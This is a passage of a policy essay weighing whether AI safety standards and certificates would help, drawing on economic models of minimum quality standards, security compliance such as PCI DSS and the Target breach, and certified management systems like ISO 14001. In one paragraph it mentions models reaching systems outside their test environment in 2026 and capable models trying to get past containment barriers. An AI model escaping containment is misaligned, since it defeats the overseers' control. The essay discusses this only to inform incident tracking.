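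A minimum that every firm already meets can still discourage the leader from doing research. Garella (2004), in *Are "innocuous" Minimum Quality Standards really innocuous?*, studied a rule fixed at the weaker firm's current quality. The leader can spend money on research that makes quality cheaper to produce. Without a rule, the weaker firm responds to the leader's progress by cutting its own quality, and the leader wins more customers. The rule prevents that cut, so the research earns less and the leader does less of it. In Ronnen's model, by contrast, a better rival pushes the leader to improve. Garella presents the 2004 result as a counter-example and does not say that minimums are a mistake.

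The shared draft, which every developer already meets, would stop the weakest developers from falling below its requirements, but on Garella's assumptions it would also reduce the leader's reason to invest.

*Minimum quality standard regulation and entrepreneurial innovation* (McCannon, 2018) reached a similar result with a model in which innovation is uncertain. The minimum standard raised the expected quality of the worse product but, under reasonable conditions, lowered the expected quality of the better one.

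### When today's best becomes tomorrow's minimum

All these rules stay where the regulator first sets them, but supporters of an early AI standard want one that rises. The economist John Maxwell described a different problem with rising standards in 1998. If a regulator responds to a firm's innovation by tightening the minimum, the firm can foresee that its own progress will become compulsory, so it innovates less.

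Japan has had a rule of this kind since 1998. Under its Top Runner programme, the most efficient appliance on sale in a base year generally sets the minimum for every manufacturer in a later target year. *On dynamic standards for energy efficiency in differentiated duopoly* (Michaelis and Ziesemer, 2015) models two firms under such a rule over two periods. In an example with values chosen for convenience, the firms would offer efficiencies of 2 and 8 in both periods without the rule. With the rule, they offer 1 and 5 in the first period, because the better firm holds back to keep the second-period minimum low, and 5 and 9 in the second.

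Total energy use over the two periods is the same with or without the rule, because the later savings exactly cancel the earlier loss. This is acceptable for electricity, since a kilowatt-hour saved later is as good as one saved now. The same trade-off would be worse for AI if the leader's first-period model were already dangerous, because stronger safeguards on its successor could not undo a catastrophe.

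The televisions sold under Top Runner suggest that firms do behave this way. Amano and Ohashi (2018), in *Ratcheting, Competition, and the Diffusion of Technological Change*, studied 854 models sold between April 2008 and March 2012, mainly from six manufacturers that made 97% of sales. Officials settled the new minimum around February 2009, and the efficiency of the best new sets jumped at about that time, as if firms had been waiting. The jump appeared only among full high-definition sets, which cost the manufacturers similar amounts to make.

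A jump on a graph could have other causes, so Amano and Ohashi also modeled the manufacturers' decisions and simulated what they would have offered under different incentives. They found that holding back was common, but found no sign that any firm gained by releasing a better set to force a stricter rule on its rivals.

In theory, a standard can lead some firms to innovate more. Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, analysed a regulator who sets a standard, sees how cheaply firms learn to meet it, and then revises it. A monopolist innovates less under such a regulator, but a firm with competitors may innovate more, because a tighter standard can hurt its competitors more than it hurts the firm itself.

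In a simple version with two firms competing on quantity, a firm's profit before research costs is

*(a − 2 × own cost + rival's cost)² / 9b*,

where *a* and *b* describe demand. Take *a* = 10 and *b* = 1, and let each firm's cost per unit be 1. Each then earns 9. A tighter rule that raises both costs to 2 cuts each firm's profit to 7.1. But if the innovator's cost rises to 2 and its rival's to 4, the innovator earns 11.1 and the rival 1.8. The innovator gains from the rule only if it adds more than twice as much to the rival's cost as to its own.

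Puller's examples include Whirlpool, which invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stricter rules. An executive at its competitor Maytag complained that Whirlpool's managers "believe government regulations can be used to their competitive advantage". Aidan Gomez makes a similar complaint about the leading AI companies. On Puller's account, the prospect of gaining an advantage from regulation could also be what makes a leading company invest in safety.

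Whether it would do so in AI depends on how much developers' safety costs differ. If one company found a cheap way to make safeguards withstand forty hours of expert attack and kept it secret, it might welcome a forty-hour rule. If it published the method, its rivals' costs would fall too, and it would lose its advantage. Sharing safety research improves everyone's safeguards, but it leaves developers like the television manufacturers, with similar costs and a common interest in a low minimum.

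The composite draft would work rather like Top Runner, because it would make the best existing commitments compulsory for everyone. A committee could do that once without warning, but if developers expected it at every revision, each would have a reason to leave its most ambitious practices out of its published framework.

A leading firm can also weaken a rule by moving first. *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards* (Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, 1998) found, as Ronnen had, that a minimum leads both firms to improve. But if the better firm can commit to a quality level before the regulator acts, the regulator sets a weaker minimum and welfare falls. The published version, *Quality leadership when regulatory standards are forthcoming* (2000), warns against long delays between a legislature's decision to regulate and the arrival of the rules. AI developers have had years to make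 such commitments through their safety frameworks, but the paper's result requires a binding commitment, and developers can rewrite their frameworks at will.

These problems don't rule out a rising standard. *Innovation Under the Threat of Stricter Environmental Standards* argues that the threat of a stricter rule can encourage innovation, and that a government sometimes does best to leave firms unsure whether the rule will come. A committee could also tie each increase to something developers do not choose, such as the tools available to attackers. A developer with unusually good safeguards would then have no reason to hide them, since they would not affect the next minimum.

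### Stopping at the line

A certificate raises another problem because it divides companies into those that pass and those that fail. In this illustration, which uses invented numbers, three developers each choose a level of safety, *s*, at a cost of *s*²/2. Each gains *m* × *s* from its own motives, such as its leaders' fear of causing a disaster, and *r* × *s* from public recognition, such as praise from researchers who read its test results.

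A developer in this position does best by choosing *s* = *m* + *r*. The first developer has *m* = 1 and *r* = 1, so it chooses *s* = 2. The second has *m* = 3 and *r* = 2, so it chooses *s* = 5. The third has *m* = 5 and *r* = 3, so it chooses *s* = 8.

Now a standards body offers a certificate for reaching level 4, and holding it is worth 5 to any developer. The outcome depends on whether people keep reading the detailed results.

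| | No certificate | Certificate replaces detailed recognition | Certificate, with detailed results still public and read |
|---|---|---|---|
| First developer | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Second developer | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Third developer | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Average | 5.0 | 4.3 | 5.7 |

In the middle column, people look only at the certificate. The first developer does better at level 4 than at level 1, its best choice if it forgoes the certificate. At level 4 it gains 4 from its own motives and 5 from the certificate, at a cost of 8. The second developer drops to the minimum. The third developer's own motives keep it above the minimum, but it no longer gets credit for going beyond 5. The certificate doubles the weakest developer's safety level but lowers the average.

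Raising the minimum does not solve this. If the certificate required level 5, the first developer would find it too expensive and settle at 1, below where it started, because it would also lose its recognition. Adding a second grade works better. If a higher certificate at level 8 were worth another 5, the developers would choose 4, 4 and 8.

Evidence from refrigerators suggests that firms often meet a standard without going far beyond it. Energy Star is a voluntary American label for efficient products. For full-size refrigerators, it required electricity use 10% below the legal maximum until 2004, then 15%, and 20% from April 2008. Houde (2022), in *Bunching with the Stars*, plotted the efficiency of the models on sale from 2003. They clustered at the legal minimum efficiency and at the Energy Star requirement. Few models went well beyond the Energy Star requirement unless the government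 had announced a stricter one.

The label also improved products. When the government announced a new threshold, usually a year ahead, manufacturers released models that met it within the same year and later dropped those that no longer qualified. Over time, more models earned the label and fewer only just met the legal minimum. Supporters of a rising AI standard hope for much the same effect at the bottom of the market.

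Houde mentions two possible reasons manufacturers did not go further. Buyers who look only for the label do not value extra efficiency, and manufacturers may have held back their best technology to avoid prompting a stricter threshold. The data do not show how efficient the best refrigerators would have been without the label, so we cannot tell from them how much the label held back the leading manufacturers.

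Throughout the period, a compulsory second label showed each model's estimated running costs, so the information in the last column of the illustration was public. *How consumers respond to product certification and the value of energy information* (Houde, 2018) found that the simple label helped some buyers take energy use into account but may have discouraged others from working through the detailed figures. Some buyers studied the running costs, some relied on the simple label and would pay far more for it than the energy it saved was worth, and many ignored both labels.

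This weakens the case for the obvious remedy in AI, publishing full test results alongside any certificate. Publication helps only if enough people with influence over a developer read the results. Insurers and large corporate customers might read them more carefully than someone buying a refrigerator would read a label. But AI test results are much harder to interpret than a running cost in dollars, and critics worry that even professional readers will look no further than the certificate and be falsely assured. There is a similar question about how ISO 9001, the general quality-management standard, affects innovation.

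*Do Energy Efficiency Standards Hurt Consumers?* gives some support for compulsory minimums that rise. It found that the quality of appliances sold in the United States increased while prices, adjusted for quality, fell, particularly around the times when energy standards changed. New models replaced old ones at those times, which probably increased competition. The Japanese televisions are a reason for some caution, because manufacturers may have been holding back some of the better products that appear after a rule changes.

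### When the benefit goes to other people

Most of these models assume buyers will pay for quality, which is their greatest weakness as a guide to AI safety. A hospital buying an AI system will pay for accurate answers and patient privacy, but it has little reason to pay extra to stop a stranger from using the same model to design a pathogen.

Ronnen considered products whose quality also benefits people other than the buyer, and gave safety products as the example. Those benefits strengthen the case for a minimum, because a firm ignores them when it chooses its quality. But they don't give the leader more reason to raise its quality in response to the minimum, because that depends on what its own customers will pay. If the buyers in the worked example cared a tenth as much about quality, the leader would choose 0.025 instead of 0.253, and any increase in response to the minimum would shrink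 in proportion. If they did not care at all, both firms would do only what the rule required, and a safer rival would give the leader no reason to improve.

Some customers care about harm to others. A government that buys AI systems also has to deal with any epidemic or attack those systems make possible, and a company may avoid a supplier whose model could cause a scandal. How much these customers would pay for extra safety is unknown, and developers can also win them with better performance.

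In Puller's model, unlike the others, buyers are indifferent to the required improvement and only other people benefit from it. That makes it the closest of these models to catastrophic AI risk. Its firms invest only to meet the rule more cheaply or to change it in their favour, so how far the leader goes depends on how it expects the regulator to respond.

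## Whether security standards made organisations more secure

Economic models show how firms might respond to a minimum standard, but cybersecurity provides evidence of how organisations have responded in practice. American compliance programmes date back to 1987, and researchers have studied both the rules and the organisations that follow them. As with AI safety, much of the harm from a security failure falls on outsiders, such as customers whose card numbers a shop has lost. Three questions need separate evidence: whether standards improved the weakest organisations, whether they discouraged the strongest from doing more, and whether certificates misled people.

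### What full compliance leaves undone

An organisation can meet every requirement of a security standard and still be easy to attack. *Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020) assumed perfect compliance and looked for the problems that would remain, to find out how often the standard's text is at fault.

They chose three American standards. IRS Publication 1075 protects federal tax information in the hands of government agencies. PCI DSS, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, applies to every business that stores, processes or transmits card data. NERC CIP 007-6 covers computer systems in the electric grid. (NERC is the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which can fine a power company up to $1 million a day.)

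Six researchers read the tax standard line by line, and smaller groups then read the other two. They had an average of 14 years' experience in digital security. Each noted any wording that could cause a security problem if an organisation did only what the text said. The researchers dropped problems they could not agree on and rated the rest by likelihood and severity.

| Standard | Requirements | Problems found | Rated high or extremely high risk | Owner's response |
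|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS Publication 1075 | 309 | 81 | 15 | Automated replies only |
| PCI DSS | 851 | 46 | 8 | One change in the next version, others under consideration |
| NERC CIP 007-6 | 79 | 21 | 5 | Discussion at future meetings, with the next revision years away |

The 148 problems amount to about one for every eight requirements. The researchers rated three extremely high risk, 25 high, 60 moderate and 60 low. About half came from procedures that the standards described in too little detail. The grid standard, for example, requires power companies to install software patches but not to try them on a test system first. The tax standard explains how to restore a backup after an attack but doesn't require anyone to check that the backup isn't infected too. Its outdated password rules forced agencies to make a worse choice than they might have made on their own.

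Four compliance specialists then checked 49 of the problems. They confirmed 36, called ten plausible and rejected three. The grid specialist, who had helped write NERC's standards, confirmed only one of nine, partly because other documents in the same family fill some of the gaps. New York City's security officials rejected one of the three problems in the top category, the one about background checks on staff, because the city already did more than the text required.

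The study counts faults in the standards but not the attacks they prevented, so it cannot show whether organisations would be safer without them. The faults still matter in practice, because all four specialists had seen auditors use these documents as line-by-line checklists, even though NIST insists that compliance programmes were never meant to be used that way.

The researchers also had trouble reporting what they found. They tried to reach the IRS nine times in three months. The federal bodies that list software flaws replied that a flaw in a standard was outside their remit. The drafters of the payment-card standard were the most responsive. The old version covered only the part of a company's network that held card data, so a company could pass with no security anywhere else. The researchers learned that the next version would extend the requirements to the whole network.

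### Certificates and breaches

Target, one of the largest American retailers, suffered a breach soon after passing an audit. Its chief financial officer gave senators the dates in *Written Questions for the Record of Chairman Leahy for John J. Mulligan* (Mulligan, 2014). Trustwave, a security company, certified Target as compliant with PCI DSS on 20 September 2013. An intruder then used a supplier's stolen login to put malicious software on Target's tills. The intruder took data from about 40 million cards used there between 27 November and 18 December, as well as names or contact details for up to 70 million people. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) put the total at as many as 110 million customers.

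Digital Transactions, a trade magazine, wrote that Target had joined a growing list of retailers and payment processors that reported a breach less than a year after passing their inspection.

The card industry had already replied in 2009, when Ellen Richey, Visa's chief enterprise risk officer, said that "no compromised entity has yet been found to be in compliance" at the time of a breach (CU Times, 2009). She was defending the standard after breaches at two payment processors, Heartland and RBS WorldPay. Visa had just removed both from its list of compliant companies, according to Computerworld. The PCI Security Standards Council, which owns the standard, takes a similar position. In *Council CTO on Verizon's 2018 Payment Security Report*, its chief technology officer says that the standards protect data "when implemented and maintained properly" and that the council does not enforce them.

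Target was certified only 68 days before the first card thefts. Trustwave may have missed existing faults, Target may have let its protections lapse in that time, or a fully compliant company may have suffered a breach. Visa's reply rules out only the third explanation. That defends the standard, but under either of the other two, a bank that relied on the certificate was still exposed.

Lapses are common. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* gives the results of interim checks, which assessors carry out some months before a company's yearly assessment. Nearly all the companies had passed an earlier assessment. At the interim check, 48.4% met every requirement in 2015 and 55.4% in 2016, but only 27.9% did in 2019 and 14.3% in 2023. Digital Transactions reported that 92.5% of companies failed in Verizon's 2013 report and 80% in its 2015 report.

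These figures make the lapses look worse than they were. In 2023 the average company was missing only 4.5% of its required controls, and Verizon thinks that preparing for a new version of the standard distracted many companies that year. The sample is also small and not random. The published percentages are consistent with samples of about 65 companies in 2023 and 35 in 2022.

But the figures also weaken Visa's argument. If most companies fall short of a long list of requirements on any given day, an investigator will nearly always find a shortfall after a breach, whether or not that shortfall let the attacker in. Target said in government filings that it expected to be found non-compliant.

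Suppose that compliance gave no protection at all. Breached companies would then be compliant exactly as often as other companies. If a share *c* of all companies is compliant, the chance that *n* breached companies all turn out to be non-compliant is

*(1 − c)ⁿ*.

Suppose compliance gave no protection. If *c* were 7.5%, the pass rate in Verizon's 2013 report, ten breached companies would all be non-compliant 46% of the time, so Visa's observation would be almost no evidence that compliance protects. That would happen only about once in 750 times if *c* were 48.4%, the 2015 rate, and the observation would then be strong evidence.

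Visa's claim can therefore be tested, but only by inspecting breached and unbreached companies equally thoroughly, preferably with inspectors who don't know which are which. Outsiders could not easily do this for retailers, because Visa and Mastercard kept the list of merchants and their assessors secret.

Comparing compliance with one requirement at a time gives a better test. In 2018, eWeek reported Verizon's finding that only 8.4% of companies with a confirmed card breach had been meeting Requirement 10, which covers monitoring access to their systems, when the breach occurred. In the 2023 interim checks, 60.3% of companies met it. The two figures come from different years and different kinds of inspection, so the true difference may be smaller, but it is still large enough to suggest that companies that monitor their systems suffer fewer serious breaches. That is more useful than the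 claim that no compliant company has ever had one.

Some certificates were wrong on the day they were issued. For their 2020 paper *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao built a working online shop with 35 deliberate security faults. A remote scan was supposed to cover 29 of them. They paid six commercial scanning services, at prices from $250 to $2,995 a year, to check the shop. All six certified it while it still had major faults, such as sending sensitive information over an unencrypted connection. Some did so even after detecting a fault that should have meant automatic failure.

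The three researchers also ran a light scan of 1,203 real shopping sites and found that 86% had at least one fault that should have disqualified them. The researchers did not test on-site audits like Target's. Only businesses with a large volume of card payments need those, so most online shops depend on a remote scan and a questionnaire they fill in themselves.

### Doing more than the standard requires

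Many organisations go beyond their security standards. *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 40 American security professionals in sectors such as health care, finance and government. Thirty-seven said their organisations had added protections beyond what they believed the rules required, and only ten thought compliance alone gave adequate basic security. Common additions included a second login step, regular reviews of who had access to accounts, and searches for intruders already inside the network. Organisations often added them after an incident or on the advice of outside experts.

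The researchers recruited participants through personal contacts, mailing lists and social media, so people who cared about security were probably more likely to reply. The survey is good evidence that organisations can go beyond a minimum standard. However, the researchers did not ask what the organisations would have done without a standard, so the survey cannot rule out that having one led some of them to do less.

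Refrigerator manufacturers, by contrast, mostly stopped at the Energy Star line. One likely reason for the difference is that a company bears some of the damage from a security breach, which may include lost customers, lawsuits or system shutdowns. An AI developer has similar reasons to protect its model's weights, which are valuable property. It has a weaker commercial reason to stop a user from harming strangers, so the survey is less reassuring about that kind of safeguard.

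The 2020 audit also found rules that punished extra effort. Two clauses in PCI DSS added checks only for companies that had installed wireless scanning or automated monitoring, so a company could avoid the checks by installing neither. The researchers rated this a low risk. The grid specialist described a more serious case, in which a power company that looks harder for faults will find more of them, and NERC can fine it even for faults it reports itself. Some companies also resisted sending their activity logs to a separate system, partly because that system would be one more device that NERC could inspect and fine them over.

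Stevens and colleagues suggest protecting organisations from some penalties if they report their own problems or do more than the minimum. Unlike the state laws that give a company a defence in court for following a named security standard, this would reward organisations for going beyond what a standard requires.

An AI standard could easily repeat NERC's mistake. Suppose the rules require a two-hour hacking test, and a developer runs one for two days and discovers a dangerous ability. If that developer is penalised for the result, and a developer that ran only the short test is not, both will learn to run the short test.

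### Reaching the weakest organisations

The most favourable figures come from Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme that began in 2014. It covers five basic protections: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, access control and malware defences. According to DSIT, the British technology department, an organisation seeking the basic certificate assesses itself and a certifier verifies its answers, while for Cyber Essentials Plus an independent tester also examines a sample of its systems.

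In 2024 the cybersecurity minister, Feryal Clark, said in the speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* that organisations with a Cyber Essentials certificate were 92% less likely to make a claim on their insurance than those without one. CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024) gives an earlier figure of 80%, from the National Cyber Security Centre's 2023 review. The government's summary of that evaluation, *Cyber Essentials scheme*, concludes that the scheme protects organisations of all sizes, including large ones that also use other standards.

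The protections almost certainly help, since they block common and unsophisticated attacks. But organisations choose whether to get certified, and those that do may already have been more careful. This selection effect could be very large. Suppose, for illustration, that the certificate does nothing, and that a tenth of all firms are careful and have a 0.5% chance of making a claim each year, while the rest have a 5% chance. If 1% of firms get certified, all of them careful, the certified firms' claim rate would be 0.5% and the uncertified firms' about 4.6%, so certified firms would have an 89% lower rate through selection alone.

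Insurance claims are also difficult to interpret because many certifiers include a policy with the certificate, often free. A firm that received its policy this way may claim less readily than one that bought insurance because it felt at risk. CyberSmart also reports that 69% of the certified organisations surveyed said they had become more competitive, but these organisations had chosen the scheme and were giving their own opinions.

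A fairer test would compare firms before and after certification, or look at suppliers whose customers suddenly demanded it. Clark mentioned that organisations that require their suppliers to be certified have fewer incidents involving those suppliers. That evidence is somewhat better because the suppliers had less choice about certification, but customers who insist on it are probably careful in other ways too.

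Few eligible organisations have the certificate. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* counted just over 31,000 certified organisations among more than five million eligible ones, or less than 1%. A voluntary minimum can hardly have improved security at the weakest firms if nearly all of them ignored it.

In October 2018 the British government published a voluntary code of practice with 13 guidelines for connected household products such as cameras, toys and speakers. ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications, developed the code into a European standard, EN 303 645, in 2020. Parliament then passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022, whose security duties took effect in April 2024. These duties cover only three of the code's 13 subjects: manufacturers may not sell products with shared or easily guessed default passwords, and they must tell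 people how to report a security flaw and how long they will provide security updates.

The ban on shared passwords dealt with a well-known danger. In 2016, malicious software called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of devices by trying common factory passwords. The duty on updates is much weaker, because it lets a manufacturer support a product for only a short time if it says so. But all three duties apply to every manufacturer that sells in Britain, including those that would never have joined a voluntary scheme. Outsiders can also check compliance without relying on a certificate.

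The cautious group recommends roughly this approach for AI. It would write down the settled part, make it binding, and leave the rest to a standard that can develop. The British case is good evidence that a narrow minimum can move from a voluntary code into law, but it doesn't show how much safer the products became. That would require counts of hacked devices before and after the law.

Mandal, Ami and colleagues, in *“Belt and suspenders” or “just red tape”?*, describe how licensed commercial laboratories have also begun to certify connected products on behalf of regulators. They question whether this works as well as consumers expect, and the example of the payment-card scanners gives good reason to question it.

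### How far the comparison with AI goes

In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2023), Ee, O'Brien and colleagues considered cybersecurity an especially rich source of methods for AI developers. They pointed to a NIST catalogue of about 1,000 security controls in 20 families and found no equivalent for AI at the time. They wanted NIST or an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum to produce one.

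About half of the problems in the tax standard were in one section, which the IRS had copied from an old version of the NIST catalogue. NIST had since updated the catalogue twice. An AI standard could avoid going out of date in this way by referring to the current version of a catalogue instead of copying it.

Security experience applies most directly to protecting a model's weights from theft, because the thieves would use many of the same methods as those who steal card data, and the same defences would help. Much of the experience with audits also applies to other safeguards. Auditors would probably treat an AI standard as a checklist, whatever its drafters intended. A standard that covered only released models would have the same kind of gap as the old card standard, because a developer could pass while running a dangerous model internally with few protections.

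Lapses between audits could be worse in AI, since a developer may release several models between yearly inspections. But only about a dozen companies have published frontier safety frameworks, so auditors could visit all of them often, or even stay on site. The card industry, by contrast, relies on cheap remote scans because it has so many shops to check.

The small number of AI developers makes it much harder to learn whether a standard works. If 5% of ordinary firms suffer a successful cyberattack each year and a standard halves that rate, a study of 900 firms that follow the standard and 900 similar firms that don't would detect the difference about four times out of five. But if each of twelve AI developers has a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, the industry would average one about every eight years. Halving the risk would lengthen that to about 17 years, and too few catastrophes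 would occur in any practical study period to detect the difference.

Security specialists also know a good deal about the attacks they defend against. Criminals attack companies every day, and investigators can often work out which missing protection let them in. Cyber Essentials has five protections, which its drafters could choose because they knew which attacks were common. But the risks of general-purpose AI are difficult to identify in full, as Ee and colleagues note, and the worst of them have never happened.

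Drafters of an AI standard would have to learn from smaller failures instead. When models reached systems outside the test environment in 2026, their developers learned that a particular barrier had failed, as investigators do after a breach. A shared register of such incidents, with a count of the tests that stayed contained, would show how often each kind of barrier fails, but not how a barrier would perform against a more capable model that was trying to get past it.

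## Whether certified management systems changed what firms did

The payment-card and grid standards mostly require specific protections, such as installing software patches. The American project on frontier AI and the White House accord look more like management-system standards, which cover how a company organises its work. Companies have held certificates to such standards for decades, in quality control, environmental management and workplace safety. Researchers have compared certified companies with similar uncertified ones, and the results differ a good deal between programmes.

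### How certification works

A company that wants a certificate first chooses the certificate's scope, which might be the whole firm, one factory or one product. It then builds and documents its management system. Under ISO 14001, the environmental standard launched in 1996, the company must review its environmental practices, draw up an action plan, assign responsibilities, and have a way of correcting problems.

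An auditor from a certification company reads the firm's documents, then visits to see whether staff follow them. An accreditation body checks that the certification company is competent to audit. If the auditor finds serious gaps, the firm has to fix them before it gets the certificate. Certificates usually last three years, with a shorter surveillance visit each year in between. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, put the initial cost of an ISO 14001 system and its audit at between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per facility.

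Certification does not require good results. A factory that plans to cut its emissions by 1% and one that plans to cut them by 30% can both pass. ISO 14001 requires a commitment to better compliance with the law, but a company can keep its certificate without showing that its compliance has improved. LRQA, which sells certificates, acknowledges in *The Future in Focus* that certification to a workplace-safety standard does not require "any particular level" of safety performance.

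A management system could still improve results indirectly. A company that has to list its hazards and put someone in charge of each may deal with some it had overlooked.

### Injuries at certified workplaces

The best favourable evidence concerns OHSAS 18001, a British workplace-safety standard that formed the basis of today's ISO 45001. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with injury figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Analysing selection and effect separately, they found that safer workplaces were more likely to get certified and that certification then made them safer still.

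Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than comparable ones. Each additional injury or illness was associated with a 21% lower probability of adopting the standard in the next two years, according to Bureau Veritas' *Harvard study shows health safety management systems make safer workplace*. Certification then reduced injuries and illnesses by an estimated 20%, and reduced those that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by an estimated 24%.

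To estimate the second effect, Viswanathan and colleagues matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how each group changed. Suppose, with invented figures, that both groups start with 10 injuries a year, and the certified group falls to 7 while the uncertified group falls to 8.75. Injuries at the certified workplaces have dropped by 30%, but some of that drop would have happened anyway. The estimated effect of certification is a 20% reduction, because 7 is 20% lower than 8.75.

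A customer choosing a supplier only wants to know which workplace is safer, so it can use both effects, but a committee deciding whether to write a standard should count only the second.

Matching cannot rule out every other cause. A company that hires a better safety manager may get certified and reduce its injuries in the same year, and it might have reduced them without the certificate. The study was also fairly small, with roughly 300 certified workplaces according to BSI, which published the standard. BSI's claim that the research could "conclusively prove" the benefits is too strong.

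*OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) found that safety improved at 211 certified American manufacturers. It improved more where operations were complex and tightly coupled, meaning that a fault in one part quickly affects the others. AI development fits that description fairly well, since a fault in one model can reach every product built on it.

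The Spanish evidence is less favourable. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) used a national survey of 5,147 firms, 1,898 of them certified. The certified firms had fewer minor accidents per 1,000 employees (54 compared with 62) and fewer serious ones (0.8 compared with 1.3), but neither difference was statistically significant. The certified firms' rate of fatal accidents was higher, at 0.59 compared with 0.05, and that difference was significant.

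The fatalities probably reflect the kind of firm that gets certified, because certification was more common in dangerous industries. This is compatible with the American finding, since builders may get certified more often than accountants while the safer builders are the ones more likely to get certified. The Spanish survey also covers a single period, so it cannot show whether certified firms had improved.

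### Compliance with clean-air law

Potoski and Prakash studied 3,709 American facilities covered by air pollution rules, 151 of which had ISO 14001 certificates by December 2001. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed each facility as breaking the rules. The certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%, a difference of about four days a year.

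After adjusting for which facilities chose to join, they estimated a much larger benefit of 7.7 percentage points, which they describe as about 7%, or 25 days a year. The estimate exceeds the simple difference because, according to their model, the certified facilities would otherwise have done worse than average. That is plausible, since facilities with mixed records were the most likely to join, and those that always or never complied were the least likely. But most of the estimated benefit then depends on the model's estimate of how certified facilities would have done without certification, and the margin of error runs from about 1 point to 14.

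The estimated benefit was slightly smaller, at 6.5 points, among facilities that already had perfect records. This weakly supports the idea that a management-system standard helps the weakest performers most, though the difference is well within the margin of error.

Potoski and Prakash suspect that the management system prevents violations caused by ignorance of the rules, while outside audits discourage deliberate ones. Managers and regulators they interviewed said much the same, but Potoski and Prakash had no direct evidence of how the standard worked. They measured compliance rather than pollution. Their later book, *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, reports that certified firms also polluted less on average.

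Clean-air law already set requirements for these facilities, and government officials judged whether they had met them. ISO 14001 helped the facilities meet these enforceable requirements. Potoski and Prakash do not claim that it would work as well if the law were weaker. Frontier AI has few comparable legal limits, so a certified developer would mostly be working towards targets it had set itself.

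### Certificates without the practices

Some companies hold a certificate without following the certified practices in daily work, which is known as paper compliance. *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001* (Boiral, 2007) studied nine certified Canadian organisations and found that, in most of them, daily work remained partly separate from the written system. Employees generally had only a vague idea of what the system required. Rigorous compliance often brought real improvements, though these were mainly technical and administrative. The study can show how paper compliance happens, but nine organisations are too few to estimate how common it is.

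Data from individual facilities show a similar pattern. Overall, facilities certified to ISO 14001 did not have significantly better environmental performance than uncertified ones. Only the certified facilities that implemented the standard well did better.

An average can hide differences between certified workplaces. If half the workplaces in the OHSAS 18001 study had cut injuries by 40% and the other half had changed nothing, the average reduction would still be 20%. A customer could not tell from the certificate which half a supplier belonged to.

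How seriously a company takes a standard seems to depend partly on who is checking. Christmann and Taylor's *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards* (2005) found that certified firms in China chose how fully to comply, depending on what their customers wanted, how closely those customers monitored them, what penalties they expected from those customers, and what the firms were able to do. Large buyers of AI could apply similar pressure, but only if they asked for more than a copy of the certificate. Pacific Institute's *Managing a Better Environment* (2000) warned that ISO 14001 could be counterproductive as a policy tool without transparency and accountability.

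### Responsible Care before and after outside audits

The American chemical industry started a management programme called Responsible Care in the late 1980s without outside audits, and added them later. A gas leak in 1984 at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and public trust in the whole industry had fallen. The industry's trade association required its members to adopt more than 100 management practices. Each company set its own targets, so it could meet the requirement for ongoing waste reduction by redesigning a production process or using less paper in its offices.

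King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, examined 3,606 chemical facilities between 1987 and 1996. During that time, members assessed their own progress, and the association expelled nobody for falling short. King and Lenox weighted each facility's emissions by toxicity, then compared them with those of similar-sized facilities in the same line of business.

Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. In the main analysis, members also improved more slowly than non-members. A stricter analysis, based on firms that joined or left during the period, showed no significant difference. The safest conclusion is that membership did not help. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so anyone looking only at the trend could have thought the programme was working.

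Estimates for 1988 to 2001 suggest that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

But the programme seems to have reduced accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, covered the same years and estimated that participation prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69.3%. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or about 15% from the same starting point. Both estimates show a reduction, but its size is very uncertain. A possible reason for the contrast with emissions is that an explosion damages a company's own plant and injures its own workers, whereas routine emissions mostly affect the neighbours.

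Critics blamed the programme's weaknesses on the lack of outside checks. Li, Khanna and Vidovic's *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (2014) describes a 1992 test by the Public Interest Research Group, a campaigning organisation. The group telephoned 192 participating facilities and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question. The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996, but these were not audits. When the group repeated its test in 1998, only a quarter of facilities were willing and able to provide the information.

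The association made independent certification compulsory from 2005. If self-assessment had been the main problem, members should then have improved relative to the rest of the industry. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. Serious accidents are rare, so their study could have missed a modest improvement.

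The 2014 draft suggests some reasons accidents did not fall further. Companies already wanted to prevent them, and by then government rules and the rest of the industry may have caught up with the programme. The kind of audit probably mattered too. Auditors checked that a company had a working management system and was making progress towards its goals, but the programme still set no limit on emissions.

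### What separated the better results from the worse

| Programme | Outside audit | What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OHSAS 18001, United States | Yes | Injuries and illnesses | 20% fewer |
| ISO 14001, United States | Yes | Time in breach of clean-air rules | About 7 percentage points less |
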